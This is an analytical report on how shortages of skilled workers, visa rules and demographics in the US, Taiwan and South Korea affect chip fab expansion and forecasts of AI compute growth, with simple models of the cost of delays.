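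Both sides could be partly right, because the visitors' work ranged from qualifying machines to fitting mechanical and electrical systems. Few people in Arizona could have qualified the machines, but experienced union pipefitters could have learned much of the other work. TSMC's later agreement with the unions gave priority to local workers while still allowing foreign specialists. A visa rule could make the same compromise by requiring visiting crews to train local workers and employers to pay visitors the local rate. That would slow the installation of the first few machines, but more people in Phoenix would then be able to install the rest.

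### Easier entry in Japan and Canada

Japan has no yearly cap on visas for engineers or for staff who transfer within a company. In 2023 it also began offering highly paid specialists permanent residence after one year instead of the usual ten. Easy entry probably helped TSMC bring staff from Taiwan to its first Kumamoto fab and open it on schedule. The fab's older chipmaking process and Sony's support may have helped too, so how much time the visa rules saved is unknown.

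In July 2023 Canada offered work permits to 10,000 foreign workers in the US on H-1B visas, and applications reached the limit within two days. This is good evidence that many H-1B workers want an alternative, but it is little evidence about fabs, because Canada has no factories making leading-edge chips. Karsten and Koslosky also name the United Kingdom and Singapore among countries simplifying visas for semiconductor professionals, but they don't give results.

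China now competes for the same people. Its K visa, introduced in 2025, lets science and technology graduates move there without a job offer. The visa alone may not attract many experienced chip engineers, especially since American rules restrict the work that US citizens and residents can do for Chinese chipmakers.

### Which change would help a fab soonest

Changes to the rules for visiting specialists would have an effect soonest, because these workers already know the work. The dates below are rough estimates that assume reforms are adopted in December 2026.

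| Reform | When workers could arrive | When a fab would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer B-1 rules and faster appointments | Early 2027 | Within weeks of arrival |
| Faster L-1 and E-2 approvals | Spring 2027 | Within weeks of arrival |
| More H-1B visas | October 2027 | Late 2028 to late 2029, after training |
| More foreign doctoral students | Autumn 2027 | 2032 or later |

More green cards would mainly help companies keep engineers they have already trained. That could matter soon for an engineer whose H-1B visa is about to run out, but most of the benefit would build up over years.

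The time saved during installation depends on how many crews need a visitor. If the other crews keep working, the delay is roughly

delay = share of crews missing × length of the wait

If workers sent from abroad lead half of a fab's installation crews and their visas arrive three months late, the fab loses about a month and a half. It could lose the full three months if those workers are the only people who can qualify one essential type of machine, because wafers cannot skip that step. Faster visas would save no time at a fab that was still waiting for its machines.

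TSMC plans to start moving machines into its third Arizona fab in September 2027, so faster approvals in the first half of that year could help the fab directly. An engineer chosen in the March 2027 lottery could not start a new H-1B job until October, and would then need a year or two of training if new to the industry. Restrictions can take effect faster than reforms, since an engineer who still hasn't been selected in a lottery when their work permit ends has to leave, and the raid in Georgia removed hundreds of specialists in a day.

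## Worker shortages in Taiwan and South Korea

Most AI chips that enter service in the next few years will depend on workers in Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic wafers, and more than 90% of its total capacity is in Taiwan. If its advanced lines are split in the same way, Taiwan has about four-fifths of the world's advanced logic capacity. South Korea has a similar share of HBM. Counterpoint Research put SK Hynix at 57% of HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and Samsung at 22%, with Micron supplying the rest. A shortage of engineers in either country could therefore reduce compute much more than the same shortage in Arizona.

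### What TSMC says it lacks

"What we still lack most is talent," TSMC's C.C. Wei said on 12 June 2026 at a ceremony for a new science park in Pingtung, a largely rural county in southern Taiwan. According to AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026), executives in Taiwan have long complained of "five shortages": water, power, labour, land and talent. Wei had just said that the president, Lai Ching-te, had told him of a plan to connect the island's reservoirs. He was comparing talent with other things that the government can help to provide, and he asked for more training and for efforts to keep people in the county.

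Eight days earlier, Wei had given reporters a different reason for the limited supply. He said that machines for making advanced chips were scarce and that the machine makers blamed their component suppliers, according to *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026), which does not mention labour among the limits. On the same day, he told shareholders that Taiwan's low birth rate could cause a shortage of engineers and technicians in the long term, according to *TSMC Chairman Wei Zhejia Warns of Engineer Shortage* (Central News Agency, 2026). The statements are compatible if a shortage of machines limits TSMC's output now and Wei expects a shortage of workers to limit it later.

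### Thirteen plants and 8,000 recruits a year

TSMC plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, which will need far more staff than its recent hiring would provide. At the end of 2019 the company had 51,297 employees, usually hired about 4,000 people a year and lost 4.9% of its staff annually, according to Taipei Times (2020). Its hiring target had passed 8,000 by 2022, Focus Taiwan reported. The target for 2026 is 8,000, all for sites in Taiwan, according to Taipei Times (2026).

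According to t.media (2026), TSMC distributed NT$206.1 billion in bonuses for 2025, an average of NT$2.64 million per employee. This implies a workforce of roughly 78,000, though that number may leave out employees of foreign subsidiaries. If turnover is still 4.9%, about 3,800 employees leave each year, so hiring 8,000 adds only about 4,200.

TSMC's first Kumamoto fab has 1,700 staff. Thirteen plants of that size would need about 22,000 people, which is more than five years of growth at 4,200 people a year. An advanced fab probably needs more people than Kumamoto, and a packaging plant may need fewer. TSMC can also move experienced staff from older lines and replace them with recruits, which is easier because its Taiwanese fabs are close together. But to open most of the 13 plants by 2030, it will probably have to hire more than 8,000 people a year or run its plants with fewer people.

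Other chip companies are trying to hire too. Taiwan's chip industry advertised an average of 47,000 openings a month in 2026, over 20% more than a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *Semiconductor firms boost hiring, broaden talent search* (2026). The figure comes from 104 Job Bank, the island's largest job site. In May 2025 the site and a government research institute had counted a shortage of 34,000 workers, The Tribune reported. Openings in production, quality control and environmental safety had risen from 5,600 in October 2023 to about 10,000.

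These are posts open in a given month, not people hired. TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Semiconductor Job Openings Surge as AI Demand Grows* says in one place that the industry filled 47,000 jobs a month, but this seems to be a mistake, because it would mean 564,000 hires a year, while TSMC, the largest chipmaker, plans to hire 8,000. TaiwanPlus also reports more than a dozen vacancies for each eligible job seeker in some kinds of work. That ratio probably exaggerates the shortage, because companies also recruit on campuses and from each other, and those recruits may never register with a job site.

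TSMC's starting pay suggests that it can still attract graduates. It advertised an average of NT$2.2 million a year for new engineers with a master's degree in 2026, the same as in 2025. The national average for new recruits with the same degree was NT$709,000 in 2023 (Taipei Times, 2025). If TSMC were failing to fill its graduate posts, it would have a strong reason to raise its offer, and it could easily afford to.

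TSMC has been much more generous to the people it already employs. Wei said that profit sharing rose by about 30% in both 2024 and 2025 and would do so again in 2026, according to The Standard's *TSMC working hard to meet chip demand would like to hike prices* (2026). Another 30% on the 2025 bonuses would cost about $2 billion, or 3% of the $60 billion to $64 billion that TSMC plans to invest this year. The increases may mean that TSMC worries more about losing experienced engineers than about finding beginners, but profit sharing would have risen anyway because profits did.

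Even so, some employees are angry. Culpium's *The World's Premier Chipmaker is Facing its Biggest Crisis Yet* (2026) reports that Wei's pay reached $78 million in 2025 and that his share of the company's net income rose by 75%. The company is so large that if turnover doubled to 9.8%, about 7,600 people would leave each year and 8,000 recruits would barely replace them.

### Fewer young people

Births in Taiwan have fallen in two stages, and the first is already reducing the number of graduates. The table uses official birth counts to compare TSMC's 8,000 recruits with the number of people who turn 24, a typical age for finishing a master's degree.

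| Year of birth | Births | Year they turn 24 | 8,000 recruits as a share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2000 | 305,000 | 2024 | 2.6% |
| 2006 | 204,000 | 2030 | 3.9% |
| 2015 | 214,000 | 2039 | 3.7% |
| 2025 | 108,000 | 2049 | 7.4% |

The number of 24-year-olds in Taiwan will fall by a third between 2024 and 2030, just as TSMC needs staff for its new plants. It will then stay fairly steady for most of the 2030s before halving. If one person in five took an engineering degree, there would be about 41,000 engineers among the 24-year-olds of 2030, and TSMC's intake would equal a fifth of them. The share it actually hires is lower, since its intake also includes technicians, scientists and older people.

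Wei has said that TSMC's employees have children at five times the national rate. The gap is less remarkable if the national rate covers everyone, including children and pensioners. High pay may also contribute to it. A vice-president of the government's industrial research institute said in FTV News' *34,000 job openings available in Taiwan’s semiconductor industry* that births were rising basically only around Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters. But a child born there this year can't work in a fab before the late 2040s.

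South Korea's birth rate is almost as low, but births held at roughly 440,000 to 500,000 a year from 2002 to 2015. The much smaller groups born since then will not reach the labour market in large numbers until the late 2030s. The more immediate problem for South Korean chipmakers is that they compete with each other and with medical schools for the same students.

### Bonuses and strikes at Samsung and SK Hynix

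In September 2025 SK Hynix agreed to pay 10% of its operating profit to employees for ten years and to remove the cap on individual bonuses. Its operating profit for 2025 was about 47 trillion won. A tenth of that, divided among roughly 33,000 employees, is around 140 million won each, or about $100,000, more than TSMC's average of $83,800. The agreement lets SK Hynix keep people without guessing the right salary each year, but also makes its rivals' offers look poor whenever memory prices are high.

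Samsung limited its main bonus to half of annual salary. Its unions demanded an end to the cap and threatened to strike in 2026. Samsung also has to replace people who leave for SK Hynix, and Micron has interviewed engineers in South Korea for jobs at its plants in Taiwan. In 2025 the Samsung group promised to hire 60,000 people over five years, but that total covers businesses from phones to medicines, so it is hard to tell from it how many will make memory chips.

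Fabs are highly automated, so even a large strike can have little effect on output. When thousands of Samsung workers struck in July 2024, the company reported no disruption to production, though it had a reason to reassure its customers. A longer strike could do more damage. One that stopped a fifth of a company's memory output for three weeks would cut its annual memory output by a little over 1%, plus any wafers spoiled when machines stopped. That loss could matter to buyers of HBM in a year when supply was tight. Training more engineers would not prevent such a strike, because the dispute would be over how to share the profits.

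The other dispute is over working hours. South Korean law generally limits the working week to 52 hours, including 12 of overtime. Samsung and others asked for an exemption for chip researchers, arguing that engineers sometimes need to work without a break on a new product. In March 2025 the government made it easier to extend the limit to 64 hours for several months at a time. In January 2026 parliament passed a special law for the chip industry without the full exemption.

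Going from 52 to 64 hours a week gives each researcher 23% more working time, but useful work increases by less if they get tired. The gain would go to future products, since the special rules cover research, not production. The 52-hour limit also can't explain why Samsung fell behind SK Hynix in HBM, because both companies were under the same law.

### Training more people and recruiting abroad

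Both countries have set up university programmes with chipmakers' money. A 2021 Taiwanese law let leading universities open semiconductor colleges funded jointly by companies and the government, and Taiwan now aims to train 60,000 chip specialists by 2030 (Han, 2026, *Taiwan aims to train 60,000 IC specialists by 2030*). Over four years, that is 15,000 a year, which would substantially reduce the 47,000 openings if most of the graduates would otherwise have chosen another field and if they want the jobs on offer.

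The colleges have trouble finding teachers. Taiwan News reported that Lin Pen-chien, a TSMC veteran who became dean of one of them, warned that many students go into industry straight after a master's degree, leaving too few doctoral students and future professors. TSMC's starting pay must make this worse by drawing in engineers several years sooner, when they could have gone on to teach hundreds of students each. *Taiwan's Labor Shortages in Key Sectors and the Skill Mismatch*, from the Swedish research institute ISDP, similarly describes a generation with many degrees but too few doctorates in science and engineering.

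Chipmakers could also recruit more people from other fields. According to Job Bank, the share of listings open to applicants from any field of study rose by 2% to 3% in 2026. But people in Taiwan don't change industries easily. *Semiconductor Human Resource Development Measures and Activities in Taiwan*, a study by the Asia and Pacific Research Center of JST, a Japanese government agency, found low mobility across the industry.

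In South Korea, Samsung and SK Hynix pay for university departments and promise jobs to the graduates. Even so, in the 2023 admissions round, Yonsei University's Samsung-funded department had more offers turned down than it had places, as applicants chose other courses, often in medicine. In 2022 the government had announced that it would train 150,000 chip workers over ten years. It expected the industry's workforce to grow by 127,000, from 177,000 to 304,000, by 2031. That leaves only 23,000 trainees to replace people who retire or quit.

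Taiwan has recruited foreigners on a smaller scale. In September 2024 Taiwanese officials and companies visited three universities in Manila, where they offered students places on degree courses in Taiwan and offered engineers jobs, according to a report by Taiwan's Industrial Development Administration. National Taiwan University's *2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Career Day* (2026) advertised an afternoon in Kaohsiung when five companies, including ASE, the largest independent packaging firm, would interview foreign students and professionals. In September 2026 TSMC and 13 other companies went to Silicon Valley with more than 1,000 openings, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, others hold recruitment campaign in Silicon Valley* (2026). Filling them all would reduce the industry's 47,000 vacancies by about 2%. Lai has promised to make work permits easier to get, but the language barrier and the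 lower pay at companies other than TSMC are harder to change.

Construction has been easier to staff from abroad. Taiwan lets contractors on major projects bring in migrant workers, mostly from South-East Asia, which helps them gather the large crews needed to build quickly. Chipmakers have also opened research centres where engineers already live. TSMC has one for packaging in Tsukuba, Japan, and Samsung is building one in Yokohama. Through these centres, the companies can hire specialists who wouldn't move to Hsinchu or Suwon, but the centres do little to ease shortages of production-line workers.

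### Do overseas plants drain the home fabs?

Lin has warned that the worldwide rush to build chip plants could dramatically worsen the talent shortage. TSMC has sent few people abroad. The 300 or more who went to Kumamoto and the roughly 500 for whom TSMC sought American visas equal about 1% of its workforce of 78,000, even if all of them were its own employees.

That percentage understates the loss, because TSMC sends people who can start up a production line. TSMC doesn't publish how many of its staff can lead such work, but if the number were 5,000, to take a made-up figure for illustration, sending 800 abroad would remove 16% of them. Those who stay in Taiwan also train foreign recruits and help solve problems in Arizona.

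Managers may be even scarcer. At a forum on 15 September 2026, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, Y.J. Mii, spoke about a talent management gap in the company's overseas expansion (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*). Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, is more pessimistic. He told the Taiwan FactCheck Center that Taiwanese companies had always been weak at running operations abroad because their culture doesn't suit it. The clashes between American engineers and Taiwanese managers in Arizona support his view, although the fab's good yields suggest that the problem is manageable. Sending the best managers abroad to solve it would put more strain on the fabs at home.

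Sending experienced staff abroad does not appear to have delayed TSMC's work in Taiwan so far. Its 2-nanometre process entered volume production there in late 2025 with good yields, and the new 3-nanometre fab in Tainan is on schedule for the first half of 2027, according to Zhang's transcript of the October call. According to Central News Agency, TSMC says Taiwan will remain its largest production base, and the company is building more than twice as many plants there as abroad. A shortage of experienced staff is therefore more likely to affect the overseas plants than the Taiwanese fabs that send staff to them.

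Rivals could hire experienced workers away permanently. Nikkei Asian Review reported in 2020 that Chinese companies had hired more than 100 TSMC engineers and managers since 2019. Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time, dismissed the report. Even if the report was correct, about 2,500 people were leaving TSMC each year anyway, so what these employees knew mattered more than how many left.

### Has a lack of people reduced output?

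TSMC expects its revenue in dollars to grow by about 44% in 2026, while its hiring target would increase its staff by only about 5%. These figures imply a rise of about 37% in revenue per employee, but not necessarily in chips made per employee. Higher prices and a shift towards more valuable wafers account for much of the revenue growth, and most of TSMC's capacity of over 17 million wafers a year already existed. Still, the company has clearly expanded its most advanced production without a similar increase in headcount.

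TSMC's investment decisions also suggest that staff are not yet the limit. Four months after Wei complained about talent, the company added another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, due to start production in the first half of 2028. It would gain little from adding a fab if it expected to be unable to staff its existing projects. Machines are scarce too, and if they arrive late, extra engineers would have nothing to install.

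Industry surveys are consistent with this, although they measure managers' priorities rather than output. In KPMG's *2026全球半導體產業大調查* (2026), a global survey of chip companies, 45% of respondents named speed and agility as a priority, which ranked above talent development for the first time in three years.

A shortage of workers could still be limiting output in ways that are hard to see from outside. With more process engineers, TSMC might raise its 2-nanometre yields faster or convert its 5-nanometre machines sooner, without new equipment. The pressure on staffing will grow in 2027, when TSMC plans to more than double its annual 2-nanometre capacity, open the fab in Tainan and begin trial production of A14. If machine makers catch up with their orders by then, TSMC will need enough engineers to start several lines at once. The number of Taiwanese turning 24 that year will be about 8% lower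 than in 2026.

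## What labour shortages do to forecasts of AI compute

Packaging was the first input to limit the supply of AI chips after 2024, followed by memory, and advanced logic is now becoming scarce too. A shortage of workers hasn't directly limited supply, but it can slow the expansion of each of these inputs. How much this delay affects a forecast depends on how long new capacity takes to build and how fast the industry is growing.

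### What has limited AI chips since 2024

In late 2024 and early 2025 the tightest input was CoWoS packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The four largest designers of accelerators (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. By the estimates Epoch AI uses, TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

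Memory became the main limit during 2025. Newer accelerators such as Nvidia's B300 carry much more HBM than their predecessors, so demand for memory rose faster than the number of chips. By the end of the year, HBM made up about two-thirds of what the four designers spent on components. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Most of the other logic wafers went into phones and computers. A designer that needed more logic wafers could therefore outbid a phone maker, but there were almost no buyers outside AI to outbid for CoWoS packaging or HBM.

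AI companies can buy most of an input's supply without that input being scarce. Almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes into accelerators, so AI companies would buy most of it even in a glut. Better evidence of scarcity is that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and that customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines to equip them.

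The supply of logic chips has tightened in 2026. AI processors are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process while many phone and computer chips still use it, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that TSMC gives AI customers priority for these wafers. This protects the supply of AI chips for now, but it can't last, because the other customers have limited capacity to give up.

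The buildings and machines for making the components are also in short supply. Much of the early growth in HBM came from converting lines that made ordinary memory, as Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* noted in 2024. Once a company has converted the lines it can spare, it needs new cleanroom space. TSMC is in a similar position with logic chips. It is converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work, trying to get more wafers out of its existing fabs, and building new fabs, but it still expects shortages through 2027, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. Machines are scarce too, as Wei said in June.

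Lithography machines could become the limit on the growth of AI compute later in the decade. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require, and its specialised suppliers need time to expand. If ASML can't deliver enough machines, extra pipefitters and process engineers would let chipmakers finish more cleanrooms, but there wouldn't be enough machines to fill them.

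Packaging plants need specially trained staff, as Epoch AI pointed out, but packaging capacity still grew almost fivefold in two years. Labour could matter more now that the industry is running out of existing lines to convert, because new fabs take longer to build and need more kinds of skilled workers.

### How a labour shortage delays the response to demand

Chipmakers have to decide on capacity years before they need it. Upgrading an existing fab takes about two years from the decision to high yields, and building a new advanced fab takes four to five years including permits, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Much of the time in an upgrade is spent waiting for machines, which take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

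If a company knows that labour will add six months to construction, it can start six months earlier and still open on time. The delay reduces output when the company didn't expect it, or when demand grows faster than planned. Suppose demand grows by 50% a year but chipmakers always plan for 40%. The share of demand they can't meet is then

shortfall = 1 − (1.4 ÷ 1.5)ᴸ

where L is the number of years between a decision and the new output. With a lead time of three years, the shortfall is 19%. If scarce labour stretches the lead time to three and a half years, it rises to 21%. Most of the shortfall comes from the bad forecast of demand, and slow construction makes it somewhat worse.

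Demand for accelerators has been hard to predict. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* recalls an August 2023 forecast that CoWoS packaging capacity would reach 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2025. By the end of that year, actual capacity was more than twice the forecast. Companies that had planned around the forecast would have been short of packaging even if they had all the workers they wanted.

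How soon a shortage reduces output also depends on which workers are missing. A lack of process engineers can reduce it within months and a lack of installers within perhaps a year, but a lack of electricians or pipefitters may not affect chip supply for two or three years.

Labour shortages matter little to a forecast of next year's compute unless they affect plants that are finished or nearly finished. At Taiwan's average pace in the 2010s, a fab begun in December 2026 would start production in September 2028 and reach full output later.

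### How published forecasts treat labour

Most forecasts of AI compute don't include labour as a separate input, and few disclose the omission. Epoch AI's work on lead times does so in a footnote, which gives the time needed to train enough workers as an example of something the work did not consider.

Its main argument is that growth will slow as projects get larger. Renting chips takes almost no time, buying them takes about half a year, a data centre takes one to two years, and a new fab takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the lead time. Investors want to see returns before committing to the next increase, so longer lead times slow growth. If OpenAI's recent growth rate continued, a company would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

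Adding a separate delay for labour to this forecast could count the same months twice. Epoch AI bases its estimate for new fabs partly on the expected construction time in Arizona and the average for American fabs in the 2010s. If those projects were slow partly because workers were scarce, the estimate already includes that delay. A forecaster should add time only if workers are likely to be scarcer than they were on those projects. That is plausible in the United States, where several companies now want to finish large fabs around 2030.

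Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether AI could keep scaling until 2030 also includes labour indirectly. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew by about 15% a year and its wafer capacity by 8%. The study used this relationship to estimate that capacity could grow by 27% a year if spending grew by 50%. The relationship reflects everything that made expansion difficult in those years, including hiring. But if TSMC expands much faster than before, it may find experienced people harder to get, and the estimate would then be too high.

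The study expected production of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year. It estimated that chipmakers could supply a single training run in 2030 with the equivalent of about 100 million H100s, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Because the top of that range is twenty times the bottom, the effect of even a severe labour shortage would be hard to notice within it.

The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, goes into more detail about components. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, which he broke down as

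growth in compute = growth in chip production × growth in performance per unit of chip area = 1.65 × 1.35

and the product is about 2.2. He expected packaging and HBM capacity to double every year, then reduced that to 1.65-fold because newer products would be harder to make. He gave lower yields and the need to change production lines as examples. Those are largely problems that engineers solve, so a shortage of engineers would make the reduction larger, but Dean did not name labour as a limit.

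Leaving skilled labour out of Dean's forecast has not made it too high so far. Dean's figures imply that the computing power of newly made AI chips would grow about 2.2-fold in 2025 and 2.3-fold in 2026. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) gives a similar figure for compute capacity, 2.6-fold, though it measures 8-bit calculations and Dean uses a different measure. Growth might have been faster still with more workers, but the known shortages of packaging and memory adequately explain the limit.

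Dean was less accurate about logic wafers. He thought they were very unlikely to limit AI chip production before the end of 2027, and that they would then slow its growth to about 1.25-fold a year, but competition for 3-nanometre wafers has begun earlier. If new fabs rather than packaging lines are going to limit production, forecasts for 2028 and later need better estimates of how quickly companies can build, equip and staff those fabs.

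The 2026 updates to *AI 2027* concentrate on AI's capabilities. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate when AI will be able to take over coding and then research. According to AI Futures Project, their model takes the growth of compute as an input and leaves out any unprecedented speed-up in chip production. The data behind it dated from the previous December, and Halstead had since come to expect more spending on AI infrastructure. The updates do not require an estimate of how many people can install machines in a fab.

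Leaving out labour makes sense if the most important events come soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The chips for that AI would come from fabs that are already running. Labour matters more for forecasts that put this milestone in the 2030s, because several more generations of fabs would have to open first.

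In an older forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) took the opposite view of how quickly AI would develop. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps they considered necessary for cheap AI to do nearly all valuable work. They estimated a 46% chance of massively expanding chip and power production, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. The main uncertainties in their summary are how much compute would be needed, how much AI would speed up the expansion, and how many years building would take.

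A labour shortage would affect the last of these, but if it cut the 46% to 40%, their overall estimate would fall only from 0.4% to 0.35%. The amount of compute needed mattered far more, since they considered cases from about 100,000 wafers, which would be easy to make, to a billion, which would be nearly impossible.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the industry can make 100 units of AI chips this year and its capacity grows by 50% a year, so it should make 150 units next year. If plants that would supply a tenth of the 50 new units open a year late, it makes 145 instead, which is 3.3% less. At 50% annual growth, output rises by about that much in a month. Once the late plants open, output returns to its original path.

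A shortage that cuts every year's addition by a tenth does more damage. Capacity then grows by 45% a year instead of 50%. After n years, the loss is

loss = 1 − (1.45 ÷ 1.50)ⁿ

With the shortage, the industry makes 442 units after four years instead of 506, which is 13% fewer. It reaches 506 units four months later than it otherwise would.

Total chip production over those four years falls by less, about 10%, because the loss is small at first. Chips usually stay in service for several years, so this total is a better guide to available compute than the final year's output.

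The second case also assumes that an industry with less capacity adds less the following year, which could happen if it earns less money or trains fewer people. If companies instead stuck to their original plans and lost a tenth of each planned addition, output after four years would be 8% lower, or two and a half months behind.

A recurring delay doesn't necessarily compound. If a tenth of every year's new plants opened a year late, but all of them eventually opened, output would stay 3.3% below its original path for as long as the problem lasted. The gap would keep growing only if the industry kept losing capacity that it never recovered, or if the delays kept getting longer.

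The table shows how the two cases change with the growth rate. The 14% row matches SEMI's forecast for growth in advanced chipmaking capacity across all uses from 2025 to 2028. The 85% row is roughly the growth in AI chip production implied by You's 2.5-fold figure if chips also improve at Dean's rate of 1.35-fold a year.

| Growth without a shortage | A tenth of one year's addition opens a year late | Every addition is a tenth smaller, after 4 years | The same, after 8 years |
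|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14% | 1.2% lower (1.1 months) | 4.8% lower (4.5 months) | 9% lower (9 months) |
| 50% | 3.3% lower (1.0 month) | 13% lower (4.0 months) | 24% lower (8 months) |
| 85% | 4.6% lower (0.9 months) | 17% lower (3.7 months) | 31% lower (7 months) |

A labour shortage reduces output by a larger percentage when the industry is growing faster, because more of each year's output comes from new plants. The delay in months barely changes, since a fast-growing industry also catches up faster. As a rule of thumb, a shortage that removes a tenth of each year's addition delays output by about one month for every year it lasts.

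These figures are in months of growth in chip production. Compute grows faster than production because the chips also improve. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a 13% loss sets it back by less than two months, and a 3.3% loss by about two weeks.

### Which case fits the evidence

The record so far looks more like the first case, and the actual loss may have been smaller than in that case. The clearest example of a labour shortage delaying an advanced fab is TSMC's first fab in Arizona. The delay probably lasted at least a few months, but packaging was limiting accelerator production at the time. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan have kept to their schedules, and its packaging capacity has grown much faster than people expected in 2023.

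Another delay at TSMC's second Arizona fab would have a small but measurable effect. If the second fab accounts for half of the output planned for the first two, it will make 25,000 wafers a month at full output. SEMI expects the world's advanced capacity to reach 1.16 million wafers a month in 2026, and growth of 14% would add about 160,000 in 2027. The fab would supply about 15% of that addition. A three-month delay would reduce that year's output of advanced wafers by at most 0.5%, and by less in practice because the fab will need time to reach full output.

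The effect on the 3-nanometre wafers that AI chips need would be larger, since SEMI also counts older processes. But as long as TSMC gives AI customers priority, makers of phones and computers would probably bear much of the loss.

Even a lasting American shortage would not by itself produce the second case. Suppose American plants supplied a fifth of each year's new capacity, and shortages cut that share by a quarter. World additions would then be 5% smaller. If output would otherwise grow 50% a year, after four years it would be 6.5% lower than without the shortages, or two months behind. For the loss to reach a tenth of all additions, shortages would have to affect Taiwan or South Korea too, or American plants would have to supply much more of the growth.

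That could happen towards 2030. TSMC planned nine phases of fabs and packaging plants in 2026, and expects its capacity for 2-nanometre chips and their successor, A16, to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US15 trillion by 2030*. All these plants need experienced people at about the same time, while the number of young engineers in Taiwan is falling. A forecaster might reasonably ignore labour for 2027 and allow for a loss of several percent by 2030.

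A labour shortage that cut output by 13% would matter much less than the disagreement between forecasts of spending on accelerators. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast for 2030 to $923 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). SemiAnalysis cited slower revenue growth at AI companies, tighter financing and delays to American data centres. Creative Strategies expects $1.36 trillion in the same year, almost 50% more, though the two forecasts may not count exactly the same products, and spending depends on prices as well as volume.

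### AI that can do engineers' work

All of these calculations assume that people will continue to do the engineering. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If it does, the shortage of engineers could largely disappear before universities can train more.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Some people expect AGI to lead to much faster physical production. The research group Forethought has called this an "industrial explosion", in which AI first directs human workers and later runs factories with robots. Binder (2026) makes a detailed case for it in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

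Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control robots, which are not especially expensive to build. Today an extra factory is of little use without people to staff it, but an automated economy could build its own workers and put much more of its output into further growth. Using American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, he estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

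This estimate is for an economy that is already automated. Binder expects the transition to be slower, with total output taking several years to double, because few robots exist and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, and factories might employ more people during the boom. AI could therefore make electricians and pipefitters harder to find in the first few years.

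In the essay *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, written with heavy help from an AI model, a Samsung engineer who develops AI for an American fab expects a much smaller effect. If AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, the engineer estimates, the growth of advanced chip production would rise from 14% a year to 17% or 18%. The engineer calls this a guess. Production of advanced chips would still be 10% to 16% higher after four years, roughly enough to make up for the 13% loss in the second case above.

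The essay's main reason is that much of the work can't go faster just because the planning does. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment needs weeks or months of testing to reveal some faults. An extreme-ultraviolet machine takes about four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including its installation in the fab. Engineers also have to wait for test wafers. If desk work takes up a share f of a job and AI makes it k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

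speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ k)

Suppose engineers spend four weeks planning an experiment and studying the results, and the wafers take 12 weeks to go through the fab. AI that does the engineers' work ten times faster cuts the cycle from 16 weeks to 12.4, so the fab can run 29% more cycles a year.

However, that calculation assumes AI would run the same experiments as people, only sooner. AI might also need fewer experiments, as experienced engineers do, especially if it had studied every machine log in the company. This assumption seems to be the weakest part of the essay's argument, because choosing the right experiment avoids slow physical work as well as desk work. AI would still lack the engineers' tacit knowledge, though, at least at first.

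The two arguments also differ on how much the remaining human work would limit production. Binder reasons that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do that one. The gain would be much smaller for a fab on its own. Engineers and scientists are 39% of the American fabrication workforce. If AI did all of their work and they moved to the physical jobs, the same staff could run about 64% more capacity.

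A fab could recruit beyond its own staff, since the same AI would leave many office workers looking for jobs. The Samsung engineer thinks a shortage of technicians wouldn't be a serious limit, because training takes between a few weeks and two years and AI could improve the teaching. That is probably right over five years but less convincing over one, because new technicians learn much of the job from experienced ones. AI could help there too, by watching through a headset and telling a beginner which part to check next, but the beginner may still work more slowly and less carefully than an expert.

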